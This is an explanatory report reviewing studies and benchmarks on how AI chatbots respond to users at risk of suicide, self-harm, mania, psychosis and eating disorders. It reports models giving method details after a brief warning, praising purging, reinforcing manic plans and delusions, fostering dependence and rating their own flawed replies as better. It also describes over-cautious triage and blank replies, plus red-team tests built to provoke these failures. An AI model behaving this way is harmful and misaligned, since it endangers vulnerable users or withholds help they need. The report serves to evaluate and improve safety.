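In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested a system of the second kind, developed at the digital health company Sword Health. A small classifier reads each new message along with the conversation so far, and its developers set it to flag readily. If it flags something, GPT-5-chat checks whether the danger is current or the user is, for example, exaggerating or describing the distant past. If the danger seems real, the system gives the chatbot written guidance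 for its next reply, based on clinical guidelines. If the signs are ambiguous, the guidance is to ask for clarification. The LLM continues the conversation, whereas Woebot replaced the LLM's answer with a list of helplines at this point.

The team generated 662 conversations between chatbots and simulated patients, with and without the safety system, and five psychologists judged them without knowing whether the system was in use. The system flagged 92% of the conversations involving risk and correctly left 85% of the safe ones unflagged. The share of risky conversations with a proper response rose from an estimated 63% to 89% when GPT-5-chat was the chatbot, and from 28% to 88% with Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model that anyone can download.

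The size of the gain is uncertain, especially for GPT-5-chat, where it could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 50 percentage points. Over-reaction rose slightly with Qwen, from 6.5% to 8.1%, and rapport was no worse with either model. The system typically detected risk at the same message as the psychologists, but almost two turns later on average, so in some conversations it must have been much later.

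The test may also have been easier than real use. GPT-5-chat made the confirming check and had also turned real Reddit posts into the patients' backgrounds, so the signs of risk may have been in wording it handles well. The team did not separate self-injury without suicidal intent from suicidal thoughts, or mild risk from severe. A "proper" response meant suitable questions, crisis resources and follow-up within the chat. The system improved what the chatbot said to people at risk, but it did not put them in contact with anyone.

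### How many alarms are real?

As with screening in a clinic, false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when few conversations involve risk. If a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity screens 100,000 conversations, of which 1,000 (1%) involve risk, it correctly flags 900 of those and misses 100. It also wrongly flags 990 of the other 99,000, so only 48% of its alarms are real. If a person needs ten minutes to read each flagged conversation, reviewing all 1,890 takes 315 hours.

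The share of users at risk may be lower on a general-purpose chatbot. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among 100,000 such users, the same classifier would raise 135 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about 12% of its alarms would be correct.

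The system that Areias and colleagues tested had a specificity of 85%. In the first example's 100,000 conversations, it would raise almost 15,000 false alarms. The false alarm rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the safe conversations in the test were all about mental health, and most real conversations are not. On a separate set of single messages, the specificity was 98%.

The acceptable share of false alarms depends on what the chatbot does in response to an alarm. If a needless question about suicide does a tenth as much harm as a well-placed one does good, asking is worthwhile when more than 1 in 11 alarms is real. The invented classifier meets that threshold even when only 12% of its alarms are real. If wrongly alerting a relative does as much harm as rightly alerting one does good, more than half of the alarms must be real, so 48% is not enough. These weights are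 invented, but they illustrate why a chatbot can reasonably ask about suicide on weak evidence and needs much stronger evidence before it involves someone else.

Human reviewers can provide some of that evidence by dismissing false alarms. In a pilot described in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and decided nobody needed to be contacted. Such a low rate of action is hard to interpret, because the alarms may have been false or the threshold for contacting someone may have been high.

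### ChatGPT's trusted contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, introduced in May 2026, that lets an adult user name one other adult, such as a friend or relative, who must accept the invitation within a week. If software later detects that the user may be discussing self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then aim to look at the case within an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message that says self-harm came up and encourages them to check in, but includes none of the chat.

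ChatGPT's trusted contact feature goes further than giving a helpline number, because someone the user has chosen learns that the user may be in trouble. It also limits false alarms and protects some of the user's privacy, though OpenAI's reviewers see the conversation. But nobody takes clinical responsibility for the user. OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, says that the feature is not an emergency service and that the contact may not be able to respond right away. The page doesn't describe any step where the contact confirms that they have reached the user.

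The feature also does nothing for people who have not set it up, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) suggests that many may not know it exists. The reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen it mentioned. A colleague then opened a new account and found no mention of it during sign-up. When the reporter asked ChatGPT about the feature by voice, it suggested that she was thinking of a different app, and only confirmed that the feature existed after she insisted.

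A few people ran this informal check in September 2026. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice conversations, which may partly explain the wrong answer. The company said ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact when someone typing seems to be in distress and having suicidal thoughts. It also reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers, so outsiders can't tell what share of people at risk the feature could reach.

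Suggesting the feature during a crisis is also late, because the contact has to accept before ChatGPT can notify them. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that ideally all users would be offered the feature before any emergency. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside found the steps simple, but thought she might have struggled to follow them if she had been very upset. In focus groups she had run, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts asked for something similar that they could set up while thinking clearly.

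### What over-reaction costs

Giving someone a helpline number they don't need can do more harm than it seems to if it interrupts them when they are ready to talk. Szoke and colleagues give the example of a depressed person who says they feel hopeless and wants to explore why, but gets only a list of resources. Users in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which also draws on mental health professionals, found such referrals dismissive and out of touch with their circumstances. One professional said that a bare number could make people feel that "the AI is hanging up on them". Most of the professionals still supported referring people to human care because they considered LLMs too unpredictable for a crisis.

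Passing a person to human help can also reduce their privacy. One user in the same study avoided 988, the US suicide and crisis line, because it had checked their location in the past. A trusted-contact message reveals less, but if one is sent by mistake, a friend or relative still learns that the user may be suicidal, and the user can't undo that.

Emergency calls can do the most damage. Saltz and Leibowicz report that helplines sometimes call the police when they believe someone is in immediate danger. This can save a life, but it can also endanger members of minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence. Some people avoid helplines because they fear being hospitalized against their will. If users come to expect the same from chatbots, some will stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, and the classifier will have less to detect. A system that reacts more strongly to each alarm could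 therefore help fewer people.

Varadarajan and colleagues found signs of this reluctance in a survey of 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Participants ranked honesty above warmth, and the more serious their problems were, the less they wanted a chatbot to escalate in a crisis. Most participants were already in clinical care, and their most common reason for turning to AI was that they did not want to burden others. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman similarly told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden and may not want to name a trusted contact.

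These preferences suggest that developers should offer more than one route to help, but they do not show that escalation is wrong. Someone who rejects help during a crisis may be grateful for it a week later, and a survey can't include those who died. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had used a chatbot in a crisis, found that some were reluctant to turn to other people because a conflict with someone close to them had set off the crisis. It recommends that chatbots act as a bridge to human contact. For the user in the example, the chatbot could ask who feels safe to talk to, help write that person a first message, and later ask whether they replied.

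## How consistently do chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide?

Chatbots respond inconsistently to people at risk of suicide, although the best recent models rarely give a harmful reply. The reply depends on the model, the level of danger and whether the person states it plainly. Even chatbots that recognise the danger often leave out a step that clinicians wanted them to take. Nearly all of this evidence comes from invented users or messages in public datasets, so it doesn't show what people in danger do after reading a chatbot's reply.

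### How much does the choice of model matter?

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared five general-purpose models on 2,044 messages from 12 public collections, including counselling transcripts, support forums and synthetic conversations. GPT-4o-mini sorted the messages into six kinds of crisis (suicidal ideation, self-harm, anxiety crisis, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking) or "no crisis". Each of the five models then answered every message three times, with no instructions or earlier conversation. GPT-4o-mini also scored the 30,660 replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria from a team that included psychologists and people with lived experience of mental illness.

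| Model | Harmful replies, all messages | Harmful replies, self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.26% | 1.2% or less |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| Grok-4-fast | 2.79% | 17.51% |

The overall rates look low partly because 60% of the messages involved no crisis. Grok-4-fast gave a harmful reply to fewer than 3 in 100 messages overall, but to more than 1 in 6 of those about self-harm. Its harmful replies, like those of Llama-4-Scout, typically opened with a short warning and then gave the dangerous information. A user could easily take the warning as a sign that the rest of the reply was safe.

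A model with a low rate of harmful replies can still respond poorly in a crisis. GPT-4o-mini had the second-lowest rate of harmful replies but the lowest average score, 4.55. When someone disclosed suicidal thoughts, it often apologised, said it could not provide the help they needed, and suggested a professional. The judge, which was also GPT-4o-mini, typically gave such replies a 3. Since its own replies received the lowest average score, bias towards them doesn't explain the ranking.

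The two OpenAI models in this comparison are small, cheap versions, and full-size models may do better. In *K-Bench*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of 33 models, in 125 configurations with different instructions and reasoning settings. K-Bench is a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases for comparing models, with 200 invented patients played by GPT-4o in conversations of up to 20 turns. Of these patients, 160 are at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, some from several at once.

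The model configurations scored between 52 and 96 out of 100 for handling risk, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. Their overall scores, which also cover qualities such as supportiveness, ethics and respect for the patient's autonomy, ranged from 81 to 99. A chatbot can therefore sound much like a competent counsellor and still handle risk badly. Telling models to behave therapeutically helped mainly the weaker ones, and letting models reason for longer made no difference on average. One of the two lead authors works for the company Kivira Health.

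### Does the response match the level of risk?

A chatbot that judged risk well would respond more urgently as the danger rose. Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and his team tested whether chatbots do this in a study published in August 2025. According to HealthDay (2025), they asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 hypothetical questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had sorted the questions into five levels of risk, from very low to very high, and the team recorded whether each chatbot answered directly.

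Chatbots did well on questions at the two extremes of risk. In the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini), Claude (3.5 Sonnet) and Gemini (1.5 Pro) all declined to answer the very-high-risk questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. Between the extremes, their answers did not follow clinicians' risk ratings. 404 Media reports that ChatGPT directly answered high-risk questions 78% of the time, while the chatbots hesitated to answer questions from people looking for therapeutic help.

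The RAND study measured whether a chatbot answered, which is only a rough guide to whether it answered well. A direct answer to a question about how common suicide is can be appropriate, and a refusal can leave a frightened person without help. The models tested also date from 2024. Other models of that period were too cautious. In a study of veterans that the review describes, GPT-4o recommended hospital for every case, regardless of severity.

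Newer models seem to err mostly on the side of caution. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 chatbots to say how soon the person in each of 112 invented cases needed care. The cases covered nine types of problem, including suicidality. All but one of the chatbots were released between March 2025 and March 2026.

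| Care the case called for | Chatbots chose correctly |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 94.4% |
| Within 24–48 hours | 52.4% |
| Within a week | 19.6% |
| Routine or self-care | 46.2% |

On the cases that needed care within a week, nine of the 15 chatbots did worse than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time. In 763 of the 786 errors, the chatbot recommended more urgent care than the person needed. The other 23 were emergencies for which the chatbot recommended care within 24 to 48 hours. In many of these, the chatbot noted that the person was deteriorating badly but also that they had no active suicidal intent or were not violent. A person in acute psychosis may need immediate help even without suicidal intent or violence.

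The chatbots ranked the cases by urgency fairly well but set their thresholds too low, so they treated problems that could wait a few days as needing care the same day. Correcting each chatbot's thresholds made it more accurate without making it miss more emergencies, though only on reworded versions of the same cases. Without this correction, the chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies also tended to raise the most false alarms.

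Weilnhammer and colleagues made the task easier than real life by putting every relevant fact into one message, typically more than 550 words long. Few people in a crisis write such a complete account of themselves. The test shows how chatbots judge urgency when they have the facts, but not whether they would ask for missing ones. Three of the researchers are employees or contractors of Microsoft, which makes the Copilot chatbot.

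### What happens when people only hint at danger?

Many people at risk never say so outright. They may mention giving up on next year's plans, or ask a factual question without explaining why they want to know. In the study of six crisis categories, all five models handled such messages worse than open disclosures. The models were more likely to reply with neutral, accurate information without asking how the person was. Arnaiz-Rodriguez notes that this happened even though models could label the same messages as signs of a crisis when asked.

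A chatbot can't easily tell from a factual question alone whether someone is at risk of suicide, because a nursing student or a worried parent might ask the same thing. Besides answering or refusing, it can ask why the person wants to know and whether they are safe, which would take the student a few seconds to answer.

Longer conversations give a chatbot more information. In 2026, the Seattle company Mpathic released mPACT, a benchmark that tests models in conversation with clinicians. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that the benchmark's suicide section has 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, designed by 50 licensed clinicians. GeekWire adds that clinicians, rather than software, scored the replies.

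All six models generally did better when the risk was explicit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best overall on suicide risk. GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harmful replies, but the evaluators found that it was not always proactive enough. Gemini 2.5 Flash handled obvious risk well but was weaker on early warning signs. In one of the worst failures, a model gave a user who had expressed suicidal thoughts detailed information about methods and told them that merely thinking about it was no issue.

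Models did worst on eating disorders, which people often describe as dieting, discipline or fitness. In one role play, a user casually mentioned a clear sign of purging and the model praised it as a smart move. GPT-5.2 was the most likely to give harmful information about eating disorders, although it was the best at avoiding harm on suicide, so a model that handles one risk well may not handle another well.

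Both news reports give rankings without scores, so they don't show how far apart the models were. Mpathic also has a commercial interest, because AI companies pay it to improve how their models behave in such conversations. Its press release, carried by WBOC, is somewhat more favourable to the models than the headlines. It says the models often recognised distress even when the user had not stated the risk directly, and fell short mainly in how they responded.

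### An avatar therapist in Hamburg

Researchers at a university hospital in Hamburg tested a talking avatar that looked like a male psychiatrist and ran on GPT-4o. *Intelligent virtual agents in psychotherapy* (Rolvien, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) reports that two psychotherapists each held 12 short conversations with it in German, half about suicide and half about alcohol or drugs. Their prompts included personal disclosures, requests for statistics, questions about famous people, and cover stories such as needing information for work. Two other psychotherapists then rated the recordings from 1 to 5.

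The raters found problematic replies in 7 of the 24 conversations (29%). With so few conversations, the true rate could plausibly be from 15% to 49%. Three of the seven were about suicide and four were about alcohol or drugs. Three conversations, all about alcohol, contained a reply with the worst rating. In one, a user who claimed to be underage asked how to get alcohol for a birthday, and the avatar suggested asking an adult sister.

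The 29% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the avatar mishandled suicide risk. In the suicide conversations, it generally avoided dangerous detail but missed chances to give a crisis number or clearly encourage the person to get help. Its instructions were to provide crisis lines in Hamburg, but it had no separate risk detector to catch GPT-4o's failures to follow them.

After all 24 conversations, the psychotherapists who had talked to the avatar gave it the lowest possible score for providing risky information, meaning they saw none. They may have been too absorbed in playing a patient to notice it, or the raters may have been stricter. Each rater watched only one tester's conversations, so the pilot can't show how often two raters would have objected to the same reply.

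### How DistressBench scores a reply

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test so far of how chatbots respond to people in a suicide or self-harm crisis. Most of the research team works for Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with data and evaluations. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 English conversations, covering 23 kinds of situation, such as suicidal thoughts, the period after an attempt, grief and psychosis. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all the others.

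Each conversation has its own list of about ten criteria for a good reply. A language model drafted most of the lists from the clinicians' notes, and the clinicians reworded almost 90% of the draft criteria and added 1,731 more. They weighted each criterion from 1 to 20 by its importance in that conversation. Three LLM judges decide by majority whether a reply meets each criterion, and the reply's score is the share of the total weight that belongs to the criteria it meets.

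Suppose a user writes that they can't see a reason to go on, and the chatbot's reply is scored on three criteria: recognising the suicidal thoughts (10 points), giving a crisis line (6 points) and avoiding any hint of blame (4 points). A reply that recognises the suicidal thoughts and avoids blame but gives no crisis line earns 10 + 4 = 14 of the 20 points, or 70%.

Among 25 models, the median score was 71.4%. The best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the lowest, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 41.2%, mainly because it often failed to detect that the user was in crisis. Example replies that clinicians had prepared for the same conversations scored 98.7%. The clinicians could see the criteria as they worked, so this score shows that the criteria can be met, but not how a therapist would score without seeing them.

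The scores order the models only roughly. Differences between neighbouring models were often too small to separate from chance, and Rein and colleagues sort the 25 models into 12 groups instead of ranking them individually. Longer replies also have more chances to meet a criterion. Muse Spark 1.2 typically wrote 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model, and a statistical adjustment for length moved it from first place to seventh. The adjustment probably overcorrects, because including a safety plan makes a reply longer, but 747 words is a lot to read for someone in acute distress.

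The scores for each kind of criterion are more informative than the totals. No single model is best in every row of this table.

| What the criteria asked for | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blame or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Empathy without flattery | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
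| De-escalation (steps to reduce the distress) | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Saying that it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models did best at avoiding mistakes and much worse at giving useful help, such as helping the person get through the next hour. Several responded warmly in more than 85% of cases but offered steps to reduce the distress in fewer than half.

The last row needs some caution. Disclaimers appear in almost every list because the drafting model was told to include one, not necessarily because a clinician thought the conversation needed it. They carry only about 5% of the weight, so they hardly affect the main score. But they do affect another of the study's figures, that the median model met every criterion in only 2.3% of conversations. If 93% of the lists require a disclaimer and a model supplies one 8% of the time, it can't meet every criterion in more than about 15% of conversations,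 however good its replies are otherwise.

### Recognising danger without acting on it

Rein and colleagues examined how chatbots respond after recognising a crisis, using only conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognition. In 35.3% of these, the reply lacked at least one step towards help that the clinicians had asked for, such as a particular crisis service. The rate was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

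Most of these conversations included some suggestion of human help, so this figure is not the share of people left without it. The team examined 200 of the conversations at random. In 94.5%, the chatbot had suggested some route to human help, and in 77% it had named a crisis line or emergency service. Usually the advice was incomplete or too general. For example, a reply might say "consider talking to someone you trust" when the clinicians wanted the number of a crisis line.

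In 5.5% of the sampled conversations, the chatbot offered no route to human help, and in 8% it offered none that was adequate for the risk. Applied to the 35.3%, these rates mean that about 2% of people whose crisis the chatbot fully recognised would get no route to help, and about 3% would get no adequate one. These shares are much smaller than 35%, but still amount to 20 to 30 people in every 1,000. They also exclude the roughly one-third of conversations in which the chatbot did not fully recognise the crisis.

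The gap was almost as wide among the longest replies as among the shortest, so reply length doesn't seem to explain it. Lenient LLM judges don't seem to explain it either. Three clinicians who judged a sample of 300 conversations found a gap of 38.0%, compared with 38.6% for the LLM judges on the same sample.

Vowels and colleagues found something similar with different patients and criteria. Models averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement but only 79.9 for exploring the risk, which means finding out what a clinician would need to know. Exploration scores ranged from 22 to 93. A chatbot may therefore correctly conclude that someone is in danger without learning whether they have a plan or who is with them.

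Better detection alone may not close this gap. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) reports how GPT-4o-mini replied to Reddit posts about suicidal thoughts. Without any help, 37.7% of its replies were inattentive to the person in some way. The figure rose to 55.1% when the model received only a classification of the post, perhaps because the label prompted a more guarded reply. With written guidance on how to respond, it fell to 1.2%. Sword Health's safety system, which also gives the chatbot written guidance once it detects a risk, produced large gains too. Both results suggest developers could improve crisis replies considerably without waiting for a better model.

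The models' scores also hardly changed as the danger grew. In DistressBench, the average score was 70.0% when the user was planning to harm themselves and 71.9% when they were already acting on it. K-Bench scores were less than half a point lower for imminent danger than for mild risk. It is reassuring that the models did not do much worse in the most dangerous cases, but they were also no more likely to include the necessary steps, and missing one can do more harm when someone is in immediate danger.

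### When the chatbot returns nothing

Rein and colleagues also found that Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of its test conversations. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user grew increasingly agitated, but only 0.8% in those about planning suicide. This pattern suggests an automatic filter that reacts more to hostile language than to danger.

A test that counts refusal as the safe response would have recorded every blank reply as a success. The team used the model through a programming interface and could not tell which company's software had removed the replies, so users of the Claude app may never get blank replies.

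The blank replies also affect comparisons between models. Claude Fable 5 came first for handling risk in K-Bench but scored 69.4% in DistressBench, below the median. Without the blank replies, it would have scored 75.3%. The two tests also reward different behaviour. K-Bench gives chatbots credit for asking about the risk, and its simulated patient responds. DistressBench fixes the user's messages in advance and scores only the last reply, so a chatbot that asks a good question gets no answer and may lose points for not giving a phone number instead.

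### Are newer models better?

Newer models are better at avoiding harm. In the study of six crisis categories, GPT-5-nano, from August 2025, gave fewer harmful replies than GPT-4o-mini, from July 2024. It also said "I can't help" less often, and instead gave regional helpline numbers and simple techniques for calming down. In the RAND study, a model from 2024 answered most high-risk questions directly, whereas the main fault in the 2026 triage test was too much caution. Those two studies used different tests, so comparing them indicates the direction of change more reliably than its size.

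Chatbots still sometimes produce harmful content. The median model in DistressBench failed about 1 in 18 of the criteria for avoiding harmful suggestions. Some of those failures may reflect strict judging, because clinicians disagreed on about 16% of these criteria. But the average doesn't show the rare replies that could do great damage, like the one in the mPACT role play.

Newer versions of a model do not always perform better. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.6% in DistressBench, about two points above Fable 5, but only because it returned fewer blanks. In the conversations that both versions answered, Fable 5.1 scored 72.6% and Fable 5 scored 74.9%. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer versions in four model families. The newer version recognised a larger share of emergencies in two families, a slightly smaller share in one and the same share in the other. Each model was tested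 on only 28 emergencies, so each of these changes amounts to one or two cases.

Chatbots scored lowest on de-escalation and crisis resources in DistressBench, but the best scores were 74.6% and 86.6% respectively, so a low score on either skill is not a limit of current technology. Non-suicidal self-injury may need particular attention because it had the lowest average of the 23 kinds of situation, 62.8%, and self-harm was also the category with the most harmful replies in the study by Arnaiz-Rodriguez. A response written for suicide may not suit people who injure themselves without wanting to die, and they may feel misunderstood if a chatbot offers only a suicide helpline.

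### Who decides what the right response is?

All of these scores measure chatbots against clinicians, but clinicians often disagree with one another. In K-Bench, two clinicians who read the same conversation gave the same rating of suicide risk only 65.7% of the time, so a chatbot that matched one of them perfectly would be marked wrong by the other about a third of the time. For self-harm, they agreed in 83.9% of comparisons. In the triage study, 50 clinicians rated the cases, and any two agreed 63.1% of the time on average. They agreed less on the intermediate cases, which were also the hardest for the chatbots.

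Some of this disagreement is about what a good reply has to contain. The clinicians in DistressBench agreed least, 75.1% of the time, on whether a reply had recognised the user's distress. If a user hints at suicide and the chatbot asks "Are you somewhere safe right now?", one clinician might accept this as recognition because it responds to the danger, while another might want the reply to mention suicide. The instructions to the raters did not settle the question.

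The models also often favored their own replies. Rein and colleagues showed 22 models one of their own replies that had failed a criterion, alongside a clinician's reply that met it, and asked which was the better message to send. When shown the criterion's wording, the models nearly always identified the reply that met it. But for 85% of the lost points, they did not rate the clinician's reply as better. When their own reply had left out a crisis resource, their answers described the omission as right in 39% of cases.

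This could mean that the models have learned poor judgement, or that some of the criteria ask for too much. Style also played a part, as models preferred the alternative 34% of the time when another model wrote it, compared with 10% when a clinician did. A high score also doesn't prove that a clinician would approve of the whole reply. Replies that clinicians said they would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, a fairly small difference from the 58.2% met by those they would not send. The clinicians hardly agreed with one another about which replies to send.

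The hardest question is when to give a helpline number. A test that rewards giving one will favour a chatbot that does so every time, even if this ends the conversation. In Sentio University's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk*, 43 therapists and trainees played clients who revealed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, one after another. They chatted with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from April 2025, and rated 829 of its replies.

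The model nearly always expressed sympathy and encouraged the person to reach out to someone, and it gave a specific resource, such as a named crisis line, in 41% of its replies. But it invited the person to keep talking in only 14% of replies, and such invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. By the time the client had revealed all seven risk factors, their likelihood had dropped to roughly a sixth of what it was at the start. A therapist would normally ask more as a person reveals more, since asking about suicide does not plant the idea and may make it less likely.

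This was one model, and therapists playing a part may react differently from people in real distress. Still, it shows why a referral and an invitation to keep talking need separate scores. A chatbot can give a crisis line number and ask what has made tonight so hard in the same message. It also doesn't need to repeat the number every time. In about a fifth of the 120 longer conversations in the DistressBench sample of 200, the chatbot suggested human help earlier but not in its final reply. The benchmark counts each of these as a failure, though some clinicians might have done the same.

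## Can a supportive chatbot make an illness worse over a long conversation?

In tests with simulated patients, chatbots tend to give worse replies as a conversation goes on, and many of the worst replies would have been harmless or even helpful to someone else. Most newer models do better. It is much less certain that long conversations make real people more ill, because the evidence of harm comes mainly from individual cases and surveys.

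### How support can feed an illness

Agreement, reassurance and constant availability help many people. Someone who has just lost a job may need to hear in the middle of the night that their anger makes sense. But some mental illnesses last partly because of what people do to feel better. For example, a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may repeatedly ask whether they left the stove on. Each "you're fine" brings a few minutes of relief, so they learn to ask again. A spouse eventually gets tired of answering, and a therapist would explain why they won't answer, but a chatbot can keep giving reassurance at any hour.

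Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, call this pattern a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop. Their test, SIM-VAIL, covers five vulnerabilities. The table illustrates how support might reinforce each one.

| Vulnerability | A reply that helps many people | What it can feed |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | Taking a strange experience seriously | The belief that ordinary events carry hidden meaning |
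| Mania | Encouraging an ambitious plan | Overconfidence and urgency |
| Depression | Agreeing that it is fine to stay at home | Withdrawal and hopelessness |
| OCD | Reassuring the person that nothing bad happened | The need to ask again |
| Insecure attachment (a strong fear of rejection) | Promising to be there at any time | Reliance on the chatbot instead of people |

The usual explanation for such replies is sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of model replies. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this training may encourage models to confirm what users already believe.

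Mania shows how such replies can add up. It is a state of high energy and confidence in which people sleep little and take risks they may later regret. Suppose a man tells a chatbot he has been up since four working on a business idea. It congratulates him on his drive and helps him write an outline. He complains that his sister thinks he is rushing, and it replies that relatives can find it hard to share a new vision. When he says he now needs only three hours of sleep, it suggests how to organise the extra time. Finally, he asks for a resignation letter and a plan for investing his savings, and it writes both.

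The man may be becoming manic, and the chatbot has helped him dismiss the one person who noticed. Each of its replies would suit a rested person with a sensible plan, but a clinician would have asked whether three hours of sleep was normal for him.

By the time he asks for the letter, the conversation also contains three replies that support the plan, and these influence the next one. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies did more to sustain delusional content than its agreement with the user did. If this is right, making chatbots less agreeable would only partly solve the problem, because one early mistake could still influence later replies.

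### Thirty simulated users and nine chatbots

SIM-VAIL combines the five vulnerabilities with six things a user might want from a conversation:

- agreement with a belief
- reassurance that lets them avoid something
- a close bond with the chatbot
- help playing down their symptoms
- permission or help for a risky action
- admiration for an extreme state of mind

Thirty simulated users, such as a person with mania who wants help with a risky plan, each had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. Each conversation lasted up to ten turns, where a turn is one message and one reply.

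Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. It was told to stay in character and draw out unsafe replies, without directly asking for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the conversations, and Sonnet 4.5 scored the individual replies. Clinicians' ratings moderately supported this method. The main score, for "concerning behaviour", runs from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful).

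The chatbots' concerning behaviour was highest with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, lower with depression and insecure attachment, and lowest with OCD. It was also high when users wanted admiration for an extreme state, a close bond or help with a risky action. Some combinations of condition and aim were worse than either alone would suggest. Users with OCD generally got fairly safe replies unless they sought a bond or help with a risky action. Chatbots did more to enable self-harm when depressed users wanted their distress glorified. Simulated users without a mental illness got safer replies, though they wanted the same six things.

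Scores were lowest when users wanted reassurance, which is surprising because reassurance can be harmful in OCD. The chatbots may have handled these requests well, or ten turns may be too few to show the harm, since a compulsion can go on for months and each reassurance looks harmless on its own.

The nine chatbots were Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and 4, and Llama 3.1 70B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging 1.02, and GPT-5 was second at 3.02. Grok 4 did worst. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, except for Grok.

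Sonnet 4.5's result calls for some caution because Sonnet 4.5 also played the users and scored the replies, and Weilnhammer and colleagues found that models score their own output more leniently. When GPT-5 played the users and scored the replies instead, Sonnet 4.5's average rose to 1.9. That is still below GPT-5's 3.02, but the team repeated the test only for Sonnet 4.5, so the two figures come from different tests.

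At least 482 of the 720 conversations with the other eight chatbots contained a reply that scored 7 or more. This doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use, which could well be lower because most real users don't set out to provoke bad replies. The team nevertheless describes its results as a floor for the risk, partly because 30 invented users can't represent everyone. The team also tested the models through a programming interface, without the memory and extra safeguards that an app may add.

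On average, concerning behaviour increased from turn to turn. It rose fastest with mania and psychosis, and it rose earlier when users wanted a bond or admiration. Individual conversations followed four patterns: some stayed safe throughout, some worsened gradually, some worsened after the first turn and stayed bad, and some worsened and then recovered.

### What happens when one message changes

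To find out what drives the increase, Weilnhammer and colleagues went back to the first reply that scored 7 or more in each of the 482 conversations. In one experiment, they replaced the user message just before that reply with a calmer version and had the chatbot answer again. The new replies were much safer, so some of the increase over ten turns may come from simulated users pressing harder, not just from the length of the conversation.

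In the other experiment, the researchers replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was also safer, and the benefit did not clearly fade over five turns. This fits the finding that chatbots tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. With the man who had the business idea, the chatbot might then ask about his sleep instead of explaining away his sister's worry.

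The lasting benefit averaged only about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, so one better reply would rarely fix a conversation that is going badly. The researchers suggest that software could check each reply and rewrite risky ones before the user sees them. It would have to do this repeatedly, and it would sometimes rewrite replies that were fine. They also warn that making a chatbot more empathetic to prevent one kind of harm could increase emotional dependence.

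### Conversations of forty turns

Real conversations can be much longer than ten turns. Alongside DistressBench, Rein and colleagues released 20 conversations of about 40 turns each, in which trained testers tried to make Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite behave badly. They succeeded in 18. The most common failure was excessive agreement with someone in crisis (15 conversations), followed by encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing psychosis (10 each). One conversation contained all five kinds of failure that the testers recorded.

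These conversations show that such failures can happen in a fairly recent model, but not how often. The testers were trying to cause the failures and concentrated on topics where building rapport had worked best, so half of the conversations are about psychosis. The team tested one model, so the results don't show whether others would do better.

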